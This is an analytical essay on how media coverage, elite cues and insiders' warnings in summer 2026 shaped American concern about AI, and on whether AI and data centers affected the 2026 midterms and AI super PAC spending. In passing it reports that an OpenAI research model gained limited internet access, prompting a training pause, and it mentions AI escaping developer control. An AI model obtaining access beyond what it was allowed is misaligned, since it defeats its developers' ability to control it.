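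Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) reviewed scores of studies and found mixed but generally supportive evidence that news coverage raises public attention to an issue, especially one that doesn't directly affect most people's lives, such as foreign policy. AI risk includes both issues of this kind and issues that people experience directly. Families see their electricity costs on their bills, but they hear about an AI system escaping its developers' control only from the news. News coverage should therefore raise attention to loss of control more than attention to power bills, and attention to loss of control should fall faster when the coverage stops.

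### Disasters and fading interest

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He found that disasters changed the congressional agenda more when organized groups were ready to explain what had gone wrong and what the government should do. Environmental groups did this after oil spills, but few comparable groups did so after hurricanes.

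AI safety has organized advocates, but its most alarming incidents may not meet the last part of Birkland's definition, which requires that policymakers and the public learn of an event at almost the same time. When a model misbehaves during training, the company's staff find out first, and the company largely decides when everyone else finds out. Such incidents may also have no victims for journalists to interview.

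Even a dramatic event may hold attention only briefly. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage cycle. At first, experts worry about a problem that the public ignores. An event then alarms the public, which enthusiastically demands a solution. People gradually realize how much a solution would cost, lose interest, and turn to something else. The problem then gets only occasional attention, though any agency or program created during the enthusiastic stage may survive.

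Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if it hurt only a minority, if its causes also benefited many people or a powerful few, and if it stopped being exciting. Harm from chatbots to a small number of teenagers fits the first two conditions well. Job losses could be an exception if they spread to most families. AI may also stay exciting longer than pollution did, because companies keep releasing more capable models.

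### Cues from political leaders

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) argues that the public largely follows political leaders and the media. People hear messages from them, accept the ones that fit what they already believe, and answer pollsters with whatever comes to mind. A message changes someone's opinion only if the person both hears it and accepts it:

chance of changing one's mind = chance of hearing the message × chance of accepting it once heard

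Suppose that scientists warn about AI and Republican leaders dismiss the warning. With hypothetical numbers, Republican voters might respond like this:

| Attention to politics | Hear the warning | Accept it once heard | Change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Medium | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| High | 95% | 15% | 14% |

Nearly all of the most attentive Republicans hear the warning, but they also know that their leaders reject it. If those leaders endorsed the warning instead, and 60% of the attentive voters who heard it accepted it, 57% of attentive voters would change their minds. Attentive voters therefore move together or divide depending on whether the parties agree.

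These signals from leaders are called elite cues. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a paper on immigration attitudes, summarizes research suggesting that cues influence people most when the issue is complex and when they know little about politics, though the effect varies with context. AI regulation is complex and unfamiliar to most voters, so cues should matter a lot.

### How attention becomes a chance to legislate

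John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why attention often produces no law. Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and others who worked on health and transportation policy in the late 1970s. He concluded that three processes develop largely separately: officials come to see a condition as a problem, specialists work out possible policies, and elections and the national mood change what is politically possible. A "policy window" opens when an advocate can join all three, and it may soon close.

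In September 2026, company leaders were describing AI as an urgent problem and a federal bill was circulating, but the president opposed slowing AI down and House leaders in both parties had doubts about the bill. By Kingdon's account, the advocates needed to keep their proposal ready until the politics changed, rather than wait for a new scare before writing one.

Kingdon also found that only about a quarter of the people interviewed considered the media an important influence on the government's agenda. Officials have other sources of information, and their views can change along with the public's. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that support for regulating AI rose among local officials between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT made the technology famous. Democrats remained more supportive than Republicans.

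### What the news has covered

News coverage of AI risk has grown over the past decade. The share of Wall Street Journal articles on the subject was low before 2016, but it has been a prominent topic there since, according to *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026). Reports of AI going wrong have also increased. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, found that incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had more than all of 2024. The database collects media reports, so the increase could reflect more accidents, more journalists looking for them, or both.

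Much of the coverage has been favorable, though. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a review in which Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues examined 30 studies and found rapid growth in coverage and "largely positive evaluations and economic framing."

North American news is gloomier about AI than news elsewhere, but it is gloomier about most things. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to classify 12,924 English-language articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. About 9,000 of the articles were about AI and the rest were not. The chance that an article was negative was:

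| | Articles about AI | Other articles |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33% | 41% |
| Other regions | 13–15% | 15–25% |

North American articles about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary message than those from other regions. The gap fell to 5 points when Piper and Pearman accounted for how negative the articles were. American journalists may have made their readers more worried about AI than Chinese or Indian readers are, but apparently by covering AI much as they cover other subjects, if slightly more favorably.

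The harms that outlets emphasize vary with their politics. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that described at least one harm from AI, including 7,893 from the United States. An article could count in several categories:

| Risk | All U.S. outlets | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
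| Economic, social and environmental harm | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| Deliberate misuse | 31% | 36% | 43% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20% | 25% | 36% |
| Misinformation | 20% | 22% | 21% |

The first category combines job losses with the environmental costs of data centers, and no category is specifically about children. A single category can also cover very different fears. Under misuse, right-leaning outlets wrote about officials making AI "woke," while left-leaning ones wrote about AI spreading far-right content. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, so free websites are probably overrepresented.

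Another 20% of the American articles dealt with the safety and failures of AI systems, a category that includes both ordinary malfunctions and loss of control. Catastrophic risk received much less attention. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that existential threats made up at most 9% of the coverage of AI's harms in any of six world regions. The share was highest in Europe and the Middle East. If it was similar in early 2026, most people who worried about extinction had not been reading about it every day.

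Journalists rely heavily on executives for comment on AI. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a study by the media measurement firm CARMA, analyzed 12,000 articles published worldwide in 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Elon Musk 27% and Dario Amodei of Anthropic 4%. CARMA's *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) found that chief executives made up almost half of the commentators in 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026, although they were among the sources the public trusted least and academics were the most trusted.

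Sanchis also recorded the objections to AI that appeared in the articles. General ethical concerns made up 32%, job losses 13%, military use 8% and environmental impact 4%. Loss of human oversight had dominated the risks in the news in 2025, but coverage had since moved toward cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons. These figures are global, but they suggest that the talk of human extinction in September broke sharply from the trend.

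### What stories about extinction do to readers

Some critics of AI companies fear that stories about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first experiment used 3,000 Americans, the second used 3,000 people split equally between the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third used 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, with short introductions. Others read about immediate risks or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

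Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely those harms were and how large their impact would be. Compared with the control group, people who read about existential risk gave these ratings:

| What they rated | Scale | First test | Repeated in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12* |
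| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36* (Study 2) | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42* (Study 2) | +0.11* |

\* Not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of the tests would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

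The first row shows a real but modest effect. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point on the five-point scale. The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger Study 3. People in every group remained more convinced that AI could cause immediate harms than existential ones.

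This is good evidence that worrying about extinction doesn't make people stop worrying about deepfakes or jobs. It is less informative about salience, because participants could rate every harm highly, whereas newscasts and Senate committees have to choose which issues to cover in limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The critics could therefore still be right that such talk distracts institutions, even if it doesn't distract readers.

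Stories about extinction may also be a poor way to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives several reasons, including that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection between extinction and their own lives. It recommends talking about everyday harms instead, and reports that a message test with 1,063 people supported this advice. Its authors work for advocacy and communications groups, so they have a professional interest in finding messages that work, but also some reason to favor the strategy they recommend.

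### The warnings of summer 2026

A series of warnings from inside AI companies began on July 28, 2026, when more than 1,100 employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026).

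By September 11, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, had publicly warned that AI threatened humanity's existence. *Fear of an AI Apocalypse Escalates with Dire Warnings from Tech World* (Brothers, 2026) describes a Fox News Radio podcast about politicians and pundits repeating such warnings. Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call.

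On September 15, *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026) reported that AI risk had become the "consensus top story" on the evening newscasts of ABC, NBC and CBS. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited internet access. The company gave those dates in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November.

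Critics on both the left and the right thought the industry was behind the coverage. Bonilla, writing for the conservative site NewsBusters, accused the networks of helping AI companies get regulations that would serve their interests. Bode (2026) wrote in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that the tech industry had "convinced the press to hyperventilate."

Company insiders started the story, but self-interest explains some of their actions better than others. An executive might welcome rules that burden smaller competitors, but an employee who resigns to warn the public gives up a salary, and a company that stops training its best models loses time to its rivals.

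Prominent Republicans soon sent a different message. President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on September 14, and *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (Graham, 2026) compared the networks' warnings to their coverage of global warming. Decoding Fox News (2026), a newsletter critical of Fox, reviewed 20 hours of Fox News from the following days and reported that the network had been defending the AI industry. This was a change from 2022–2024, when, according to Allaham and colleagues, right-leaning outlets discussed extinction and loss of control while left-leaning ones wrote more about AI's unreliability.

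Zaller's account predicts that these opposing cues would divide the public, but some of the division came before them. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By mid-September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. YouGov had published them by September 15, so Trump's remark the day before can explain little of the gap. Earlier cues and liberals' distrust of a president who opposes regulation may have contributed.

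YouGov has also noted that its polls on the subject differed in which questions came first and in who answered the question about concern. These differences could easily shift overall concern, but they are less likely to raise it among liberals alone.

### What the timing shows

Measuring the effect of the warnings would require polls that asked the same question just before July 28, soon after it and again in late September. The available polls are much further apart. The share who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed between March and September. The warnings evidently didn't cause a large rise in this kind of pessimism, but they could have had a small effect. Chance alone can produce a difference of about four points between two polls of 1,000 people each.

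The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast did not obviously rise either. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) put it at 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll in May, and Ortutay and Sanders reported 64% from the AP-NORC poll in late September. The pollsters and questions differ, so the lower figure is not evidence of a decline.

Worry about jobs was growing before the warnings began. In May, 79% of Americans told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of U.S. jobs over the next decade, up from 73% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 62% to 75%. Young people looking for work may have been reacting to what they saw firsthand, although executives' announcements about AI and layoffs were also in the news.

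Before the summer, many people already expected a catastrophe from AI. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on June 3. In it, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. A quarter of respondents both thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two. These people saw the danger, so the warnings only needed to make it seem urgent, which is the kind of effect that agenda-setting research predicts.

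The rise in priority that Navigator found between December 2025 and October 2026 fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Those ten months also included fights over data centers and most of an election campaign, and the increase could have come before July.

News coverage also affects which polls exist, because pollsters ask more questions about a subject when it is in the headlines. One example is the survey in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which came out on September 16, following the industry's warnings. About two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Without an earlier survey that asked the same question, readers can mistake a long-standing fear for a new one.

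The public could also have influenced the companies. Most Americans had been saying for months that AI was moving too fast, so executives who expected regulation had a reason to ask for it on their own terms. That could help explain the September call for a slowdown, but it is a poor explanation for OpenAI's second pause, which followed an incident inside the company. The public therefore seems to have followed insiders on loss of control, at least in how urgent the issue seemed. Public worry about jobs, however, was already rising before the insiders spoke up.

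## Whether AI changed votes in the 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on November 3, 2026. As of December 4, they had won 260 House seats and Republicans had won 173 (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on December 12. In the Senate, Democrats gained nine seats and will have a 56–44 majority, counting two independents who side with them.

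Legislators deciding whether it is risky to oppose AI rules will want to know whether anyone lost their seat because of AI. Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers helped shape key races, and Christian Britschgi concluded in Reason that it was "the data center election after all." Alex Lundry, who had tracked every local vote on data centers, disagreed in *Data Center Doldrums* (2026). Lundry thought that voters cared about affordability and that data centers were the visible part of that problem. A few days before the vote, Hashim and colleagues predicted that no candidate would be able to credibly claim to have won or lost because of AI, though they expected it to play a small part in many people's decisions.

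### Why the polls range from under 1% to 57%

Both sides can cite polls, because the share of voters who said AI or data centers mattered varied enormously:

| Poll | Timing | Question | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | October | Most important issue for their vote, in their own words | AI or data centers | Under 0.5% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | October | Most important problem facing the country, from a list | AI | 3% |
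| NBC News | October | Most important issue facing the country, from a list | AI data centers | 3% |
| TrueDot.ai | Late October | Most important issue for their vote, out of 15 | Data centers | 3% |
| Cygnal | After the election | What drove their vote, from a list | AI | 1% |
| TrueDot.ai | Late October | How much candidates' positions influenced their vote | Data centers | 57% a lot or some |
| NBC News exit poll | At the election | How big a factor in their vote for Congress | AI and data centers | 56% crucial or major |
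| AP Voter Poll | At the election | How big a factor in their vote | AI data centers | About 25% crucial |

The low figures all come from questions that allowed only one answer, while the high ones come from questions about how much a particular issue mattered, which did not require people to rank it against anything else.

A hypothetical voter in Ohio blames a new data center for the rise in her power bill. She says "prices" when a pollster asks her to name her most important issue, and she picks the cost of living when given a list. When an exit pollster asks about data centers, she calls them a major factor in her vote, but she says the same about prices, corruption and the war in Iran. Her answers are honest and consistent, but only the exit poll would count her as having voted on data centers.

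Many real voters answered the exit poll this way. In NBC's poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran, 73% immigration enforcement and 56% AI and data centers. These shares add up to 382%, so the average voter rated almost four of the five issues that highly. If voters could have named only one issue, most would have had to leave out AI and data centers.

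A list also reminds people of issues they wouldn't have thought of. In the open New York Times/Siena question, even the economy got only 22%, and AI tied for 19th place. One thousand hypothetical voters could produce all three kinds of result without anyone changing their mind:

| Voters | Name AI or data centers unprompted | Pick them from a list | Call them a crucial or major factor |
|---|---|---|---|
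| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 26 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 530 | No | No | Yes |
| 440 | No | No | No |
| **Share of all 1,000** | **0.4%** | **3%** | **56%** |

The timing of the polls matters much less. Cygnal asked after the election, when people might exaggerate an issue to justify their vote, and got only 1%. TrueDot asked before the election and got both 3% and 57%.

### How much the exit polls exaggerate

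TrueDot also ran an experiment that suggests the exit poll figures are too high. It randomly split 1,952 registered voters in half. It asked one half how much candidates' data center positions had influenced them, and 57% chose "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and put the follow-up question only to people who said yes. In that entire half, 33% said that data centers had influenced them.

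Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than four or five points between halves of about 976 people each, so nearly all of the 24-point difference comes from the wording. Many people will say an issue had some effect if the question assumes that it did. OpenAI paid for the survey and might prefer the lower number, but that doesn't affect the comparison between the two halves. The lower figure could be slightly too low, since some people may say no to avoid another question.

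The exit polls are at least consistent with each other. NBC found that 23% of voters called AI and data centers crucial, close to the AP Voter Poll's one in four. The AP figure comes from a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), so it is not a sampling fluke. CBS News also reported that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but this may not be independent confirmation, because CBS and NBC have shared an exit poll in past elections.

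Even the 33% in TrueDot's stricter test only say that data centers influenced them, and people are not good judges of what influences them. In the surveys Niemi and Bartels studied, voters did not give more weight to the issues they called important. Some of TrueDot's 33%, such as committed Democrats, would have voted the same way anyway.

### Whether voters meant AI or data centers

The exit polls asked about data centers, so the 56% does not measure how many voters were worried about AI systems. When TrueDot asked what concerned people about data centers, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% chose harm from AI, 15% chose strain on the power grid, and 13% chose water use.

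Other researchers let people explain their opposition in their own words. In an August survey of 1,000 adults by the University of Massachusetts, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% mentioned effects on their quality of life, such as noise. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by researchers who worked on the survey, quotes one person who feared a data center would drain the region's water.

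Distrust of the technology plays some part. At the event Mills covered, the pollster Brent Buchanan said that people in his focus groups called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works," and that some wondered whether the centers would expand surveillance. Telling participants that data centers power GPS and Netflix did little to persuade them; they replied that those services already worked fine.

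Questions about AI alone produced much lower figures, but they allowed only one answer. None of the polls in the table asked voters to rate AI, separately from data centers, as a factor in their vote. If one had, a large share would probably have called AI a major factor, for the same reason that so many called data centers one.

### What the local votes measured

Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or allowed construction. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring a review of data centers and other large developments.

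Lundry used a broader definition and counted 47 measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. The restrictive side won 46:

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether residents want data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause (all in Maine) | 7 | 74% |
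| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| General planning rule that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
| Conditions on tax breaks | 1 | 87% |

In Wilmington, Ohio, residents collected signatures to challenge the city council's rezoning of about 546 acres for a data center. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn the rezoning. Larger places voted similarly, including Alhambra, a California city of 80,000 people, where 83% of voters chose to lock in the city's data center ban.

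These results show that the opposition to data centers found in polls carries over to actual votes. Support for background checks on gun buyers carried over much less in the 2016 votes in Maine and Nevada. Across all 47 measures, 73% of votes went to the restrictive side, close to the 76% of voters nationally who told exit pollsters they opposed a data center in their community.

The local votes are weak evidence of how much the issue mattered nationally. Most places had no such measure, and many of those that did already had a dispute. Wilmington, for example, voted because its council had approved a project and residents angry about it collected signatures. Votes in towns like this are likely to overstate concern in the country as a whole.

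The measures also drew only about 260,000 votes, equal to about 0.2% of the 119 million cast in the House elections. The number of voters was smaller still, since a Wilmington resident could vote on four measures.

Even in these towns, a ballot measure records which side people take but not how much they care. A resident who has spent a year fighting a data center gets the same single vote as a neighbor who first thought about it in the voting booth. Both can still vote for their usual party. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School observed that in places that restricted data centers, Democrats and Republicans differed little on the question.

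Voters overwhelmingly rejected data centers they could picture, but split almost evenly on procedures for reviewing large projects. That split is a warning for advocates of AI regulation, because most proposals for regulating frontier AI are also procedures, such as testing and outside review. These five votes concerned land use in small places, so they are weak evidence about AI rules, but they suggest that people who are angry about a data center won't automatically support a review process.

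### Other explanations for the Democratic victory

Democrats had good reasons, apart from AI, to expect a strong result. *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) lists high prices for necessities, the war in Iran and its effect on gas prices, and the usual midterm losses of the president's party. Garofalo thinks the opposition to data centers was an early sign of the result, but adds that few people predicted how large the victory would be. The victory may have been larger than expected because forecasters underestimated the effect of data centers, but they could equally have underestimated the effect of prices, the war or anger at the president.

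Voters said that prices and Donald Trump influenced their votes much more than AI did. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,000 midterm voters for Navigator Research, in which inflation and the cost of living motivated the most people. Health care, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran also mattered. People who voted for Trump in 2024 and then abandoned his party were particularly likely to describe their vote as one against him. According to Commander, Trump partly conceded that the war might have contributed to his party's losses.

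Living costs and data centers overlap as explanations, though. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters thought that a data center in their area would make their electricity more expensive. Britschgi argues from this that anger about data centers adds to a more general anger about prices, so data centers are more important than the 3% who call them the top issue would suggest.

This is plausible, but it makes the effect harder to define. A voter who was angry about her power bill and blamed a data center might still have voted against the incumbent if she had blamed the gas company instead. Data centers changed her vote only if they made her angrier than the bill alone would have, or gave her a better reason to think the other candidate would help. Jake Johnson, the Democratic candidate in Minnesota's 1st district, combined the two issues on a billboard that read "We need lower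 prices, not data centers."

Another possibility is that data centers mattered to voters but didn't help either party, because candidates in both parties had turned against the centers. Britschgi uses this argument to explain why Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, a pattern he acknowledges is evidence against his view of the election.

The University of Massachusetts researchers think voters still saw a difference between the parties, and that Republicans' ties to an unpopular AI industry may have hurt them. The group Climate Power also claims Democrats had an advantage, citing a Hart Research exit poll that gave them a 21-point lead on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026).

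Climate Power campaigns on climate policy and wants Democrats to see data centers as a winning issue. The Democrats' 21-point lead on data centers suggests that voters saw a difference between the parties. However, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters in NBC's exit poll preferred Democrats on almost every issue. People who have decided to vote for a party tend to say it would do better on any issue a pollster asks about. Climate Power would have a stronger case if it showed that the Democrats' lead on data centers was larger than their lead on issues nobody campaigned on.

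### Why opponents of data centers mostly voted Democratic

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a local data center voted for Democrats, and concludes that the opposition benefited Democratic candidates. But 62% of people who identified as Republicans were also opposed, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. The share opposed was 87% among Democrats and 78% among independents.

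The pattern could appear even if data centers changed no votes at all. Suppose that 1,000 voters oppose data centers at these rates. Within each group, opponents and everyone else vote Democratic at the same rate, which is 97% for Democrats, 60% for independents and 6% for Republicans. The sizes of the groups and these voting rates are hypothetical:

| | Voters | Oppose a local data center | Opponents voting Democratic | Everyone else voting Democratic |
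|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 380 | 331 | 321 of 331 | 48 of 49 |
| Independents | 270 | 211 | 127 of 211 | 35 of 59 |
| Republicans | 350 | 217 | 13 of 217 | 8 of 133 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **759** | **461 of 759 (61%)** | **91 of 241 (38%)** |

Opponents of data centers were 23 points more likely to vote Democratic, but this does not show that their opposition influenced their vote. The gap may exist only because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centers. To find an effect, exit pollsters would need to compare voters within each party. If independents who opposed data centers voted Democratic much more often than other independents, that would be better evidence, although the two groups could still differ in other ways.

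Six in ten Republicans in the exit poll opposed having a data center nearby, and their party's president was one of the few national politicians still praising the industry, but most of them voted Republican anyway. Their opposition was real, since similar majorities opposed data centers in ballot measures in Republican areas, but it didn't outweigh their other reasons for supporting the party.

### How large an effect could have been

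AI almost certainly didn't decide who controls Congress. Democrats could have lost 42 of their 260 House seats and five of their 56 Senate seats and still controlled both chambers. They led the national House vote by about 14 points, and AI could account for that whole lead only if it had caused about 7% of all voters to switch from Republicans to Democrats. If everyone in Cygnal's 1% had switched that way because of AI, Democrats would still have led by about 12 points without it.

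Data centers could still have decided individual races. After a recount, Johnson won Minnesota's 1st district by 163,154 votes to 162,837, a margin of 317. If data centers persuaded 159 people to switch to Johnson, about one voter in 2,000, they decided the race. That seems quite likely, since Johnson put the issue on a billboard. But the war, grocery prices or the weather could also have decided a race this close, so a victory like Johnson's can't show that data centers mattered more than other issues.

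Larger upsets are also hard to interpret. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, points to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd district as a sign of data centers' role. Stockton University found that 52% of New Jersey voters opposed data centers in the state and 65% opposed them in their own town. But the Democratic share of the House vote rose by about nine points nationwide, and a swing that large will produce surprises even in places with no data centers.

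The Senate result in Texas is also hard to attribute to data centers. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that data centers featured in Democratic platforms there all the way down the ballot. James Talarico, who won the Senate race, wanted to end a sales tax exemption for data centers that may cost the state $3.3 billion. But Democrats also gained Senate seats that year in other conservative states, including Alaska, Kansas and Mississippi, so his win doesn't need an explanation specific to Texas.

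### What data would isolate an AI effect

The most direct approach is a voter panel, in which researchers interview the same people several times. They could record people's views on data centers, AI, prices and the president in 2025, before data centers became a major issue, and then ask how they voted in 2026. If data centers changed votes, people who turned against them should have moved toward Democrats more than people who didn't but who started with the same party, income and opinion of Trump.

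Some voters may have stopped supporting Trump because of prices and only then adopted the Democratic view of data centers, in which case their vote changed their opinion. A survey that interviewed the same voters several times during 2026 could show which came first.

Researchers could also compare similar districts, using the change in the vote since the previous election:

effect = change where a developer proposed a data center − change in similar places without one

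Suppose the Democratic share rose from 40% to 51% in districts with a proposed data center, and from 40% to 50% in otherwise similar districts. The estimated effect of the proposal would be one point (11 minus 10), and the other ten points would be due to whatever moved voters in both groups.

Similar districts are hard to find. Data center developers look for cheap land, strong power lines and friendly officials, and places with these features might have moved toward Democrats at a different rate even without a data center. Comparing precincts within a single county would help, because voters near a proposed site and voters 20 miles away have mostly the same candidates, local news and electricity prices. But this comparison only detects the effect of living near a project. If national news turned voters everywhere against data centers, the change would appear in both groups and cancel out.

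A conjoint experiment could test whether candidates' positions affect votes when voters know them. Researchers would vary each hypothetical candidate's party and positions on data centers, AI testing and living costs. This would separate the effect of AI rules from that of data centers, which the exit polls didn't do. But it would probably overstate the effect on a real election, since many voters never learn where their candidates stand on AI.

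Fear of AI systems themselves is harder to study than opposition to data centers, because a frontier model poses much the same risk to everyone in the country. Researchers can't compare districts where loss of control is a local issue with districts where it isn't. They would have to compare individuals instead, so a panel survey with separate questions about loss of control, jobs and data centers would be especially useful before the 2028 election.

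## What campaign money and messages about AI achieved

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Candidates and parties spent tens of millions more on ads about data centers and technology companies. This money could have changed how people voted. Even if it didn't, it could have changed which positions politicians dare to take.

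### Who paid, and what they wanted

The super PAC network Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. The industry argues that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and help China, according to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026). Koltai found in campaign finance filings that the network raised $125 million from OpenAI's Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders (*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, 2026). By early November its main committee had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million to Think Big, which courts Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, which courts Republicans.

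Some of the network's money is harder to trace. The network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept.

Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants stronger AI safeguards, doesn't have to name its donors. It gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, a super PAC for Democratic candidates, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, its Republican counterpart, and $1 million to the bipartisan Public First PAC. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the group's largest known donor, Anthropic, stipulated that its money could not be used on elections. Other donors therefore presumably paid for the ads, though Anthropic's gift may have freed up their money by covering the group's other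 costs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC network.

### The races they entered

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, by Sledge's count. In the March primaries, Leading the Future backed two Republicans for the House, Chris Gober in Texas and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, and both became their party's nominee. Public First's committees advertised for the Texas candidates Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican, and Colin Allred, a Democrat.

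The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. In October 2025, Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* had predicted that industry super PACs would target Alex Bores and the California state senator Scott Wiener, because defeating two legislators who wrote state AI safety bills would deter other politicians. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the combined figure slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of what the two networks spent in primaries.

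Bores came second, despite having nearly twice as much AI money on his side as against him. The industry donors got the defeat they wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Wiener was still on the ballot in November.

After the primaries, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, largely in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

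The main exception was South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future supported Republican senator Darline Graham. Estimates of the AI money supporting her range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" in ads and won.

The writer Molly White tracks political spending by technology companies. These are the AI networks' bets in the New York primary and in the competitive November races that White (2026) lists in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*:

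| Race | AI network's bet | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, primary | Leading the Future, $8.1 million against Bores | Bores lost |
| New York 12th, primary | Public First, about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1–4.8 million for Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Buckhout (R) in the primary | Buckhout won the primary, lost in November |
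| Colorado 8th | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
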